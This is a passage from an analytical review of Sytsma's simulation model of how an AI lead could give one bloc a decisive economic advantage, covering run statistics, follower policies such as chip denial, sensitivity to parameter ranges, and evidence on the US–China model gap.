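| Development flywheel | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 | Doubles in 1 year | Doubles in 4.5 years |

All three end up in the last column because the leader's hardware lead doesn't keep pace with its deployment lead. The hardware shortage keeps the lead from widening in the stable-gap scenario and makes it widen much more slowly in the flywheel scenario.

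In the model, a lead can keep growing through a hardware shortage, even though the technology keeps leaking to the follower. But a shortage never widens the lead faster than plentiful hardware would, so the equations support a weaker claim than Sytsma's word for this loop, "moat", might suggest.

### The 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing each parameter at random from its range, with every value equally likely. He counted how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap, which is an extreme outcome. To open that gap from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its output on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire output.

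| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In every batch, 20% to 24% of the runs converged, meaning the lead would eventually disappear. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often runs converged, because convergence depends on the feedbacks and decay rates.

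The remaining decisive runs, about 28% of all runs, did not reach a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average 1.3 times the follower's. If the two had started equal, their yearly growth rates would have differed by 1.3 percentage points. Gaps of that size are common between countries today and aren't considered dominance. The total share of decisive runs, nearly 80%, is therefore a poor measure of how often a bloc would be left far behind.

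Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma counted any run with a positive λ₁ in this group, even if another loop produced much of the gap. Of the rest, 80 reached that gap through the hardware loop and two through the development flywheel alone.

The flywheel's inequality holds for about 86% of the combinations in Sytsma's ranges in which technology leads fade. But most runs that start with the inequality satisfied soon become short of the chips needed to keep the flywheel turning.

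Self-reinforcing technology also widens the gap faster. Sytsma's own summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with it and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs take about three years.

### What the follower could do

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy, at three strengths, prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

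| Policy | Strength | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Prevented, technology leads fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The last column is based on only about 80 runs.

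Denial works so much better when technology leads fade because it weakens several links in the hardware loop at once. It does poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because of how Sytsma defined the policy. The medium version lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and the strong version by 0.06, while the sampled values go up to 0.5. A run that starts with λ₁ at 0.3 still has it at 0.24 under the strong version. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better, but the model can't be used to determine whether a follower could impose one.

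A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to impose any of these measures. It or its allies would need to control suppliers that the leader couldn't replace. The American export controls on AI chips are the opposite case, in which the leader restricts the follower.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this where technology is self-reinforcing. Strong denial works in about 25% of those runs if it starts early enough, twice its success rate when it starts at a fivefold gap. Where technology leads fade, strong denial does about equally well across the earlier starting points, and the table shows that it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A follower there would therefore gain more from a forceful policy than from a slightly earlier one.

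### How far the ranges decide the result

Sytsma writes in his summary that "Decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The simulations can't establish this, because they count how many combinations of assumptions lead to dominance, and he chose the ranges for those assumptions.

The range for λ₁ matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it is positive, and every positive value makes the lead widen wherever the other parameters fall in their ranges. That alone would make about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs divergent. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500.

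With these two rates, readers can substitute their own probability that technology leads feed on themselves.

| Chance that λ₁ is positive | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

Someone who thinks self-reinforcement is unlikely should expect a hundredfold gap to be rare, even if they accept all the other parameter ranges. Sytsma reports that changing capital's share of income, the depreciation rate or the hundredfold threshold had little effect on these shares, but does not report a check with a narrower range for λ₁.

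The top of that range is also weakly supported. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months and that automated research might make progress three to six times as fast. He took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gave 0.53 a year, which he rounded to 0.5.

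But 0.53 is the amount by which the technology gap widens each year, multiplying the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's by 1.7. In the model, λ₁ multiplies the gap itself, so the gap widens faster as it grows. If the gap starts at 0.5, widening by a steady 0.53 a year brings it to 5.8 after ten years, a 330-fold lead. With λ₁ at 0.5, it reaches 74, which implies a lead too large to have physical meaning. Even steady widening would produce dominance after ten years, but only if the follower went without automated research for the whole decade.

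The head starts are also large. In the 24-month batches, an average draw would put the leader 2.7-fold ahead in each of technology and deployment if nothing faded in the meantime. With fast investment, that is a sevenfold lead in income, already past the point where Sytsma's follower begins to respond.

### If catch-up strengthens as the gap grows

The equations are linear, so each effect stays proportional to the size of the gap. If self-reinforcement is stronger than fading when the leader is 10% ahead, it is still stronger when the leader is a million times ahead. Sytsma notes in a footnote that followers might catch up more strongly as the gap widens, because they would have more to copy. Fewer leads would then widen, and those that did would eventually stop widening, though at a very large gap.

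An older literature on growth shows what this would involve. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare two equations for how much faster a country grows by copying the leader. In the first, which the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966,

extra growth from copying = k × (leader's level ÷ follower's level − 1)

where k measures how good the follower is at copying. A follower at half the leader's level gets k, and one at a hundredth of it gets 99 × k. Extra growth on that scale eventually outweighs any advantage that is merely proportional to the logarithm of the ratio. The table uses this equation in place of Sytsma's fading, for a technology lead that feeds on itself at 0.3 a year, and leaves out the deployment loop.

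| k | Where the technology lead settles |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 150-fold |
| 0.05 | 18-fold |
| 0.1 | 6.7-fold |
| 0.3 or more | It closes |

Sytsma's remark is therefore right in this version of the model, but the lead becomes "very large" only if the follower is bad at copying. At k = 0.05, the lead stops widening well short of a hundredfold.

The second equation is less encouraging for followers:

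extra growth from copying = k × (1 − follower's level ÷ leader's level)

Here, copying can never add more than k, however far behind the follower is, because a country may lack the skills or equipment to use very advanced methods. With the same self-reinforcement of 0.3 and a k of 0.5, the tipping point is a lead of about threefold. Smaller leads close and larger ones widen without limit. Sytsma's advice to act early would then matter much more than it does in his own model.

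Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two equations on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the second fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States in productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly. Major AI powers have far more schooling than this, so the equivalent threshold for them would have to be something else, perhaps a minimum supply of advanced chips.

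### Human work, trade and theft

Sytsma also considers what happens if AI can't fully replace people. A 1% lead in deployment then raises the leader's effective labour by less than 1%. He finds that this shortfall weakens the loops at first but fades as AI takes over more of the work. That holds only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the shortfall grows. A 1% lead adds 0.5% to effective labour when machines supply as much work as people, but only 0.09% when they supply ten times as much. So while some necessary work remains human, a lead in deployment becomes less and less valuable, as extra machines do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

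The two blocs don't trade goods or AI services. The model represents copying only through the fixed decay rates, and it has no third countries to sell to both sides. This simplification is reasonable for rivals that are cutting their ties, but poor for trading partners. In Davidson's example of German factories that rent American AI, the technology gap would hardly matter to the factories. The equations also leave out his observation that countries which trade freely tend to grow together.

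The follower can also benefit in a two-country model with a different structure. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States and finds a stable American lead as long as AI mainly helps people work. When AI agents produce output on their own, the number of agents matters more, and China gains ground because its agents multiply quickly.

Copying might also be much faster than Sytsma assumes. In his fastest case, about 26% of a technology gap closes in a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind in AI capability, with diffusion closing about 11% of the gap each month, or 72% in a year. Diffusion supplies most of the follower's progress at first but weakens as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan chose this rate to match a scenario by the AI Futures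 Project, so it isn't a measurement. The rate also applies to AI models, which should spread faster than the ability to run a whole economy with them.

Theft could close the technology gap all at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a large lead in capability is unlikely to last, because developers can't currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). A smooth decay rate can't represent this. If the follower stole the leader's best model every two years, a self-reinforcing lead would restart from almost nothing each time.

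The technology gap between the United States and China has fluctuated, with no clear sign of runaway growth. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported in *China closes the technology gap with the US* that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. But in November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

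In the summary, Sytsma warns against reading too much into a narrow gap between models, because differences in deployment and hardware may persist. A follower can get a model nearly as good as the best without stealing it. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. But running a downloaded model still takes chips, and Chinese companies' small share of the world's AI computing power has been shrinking.
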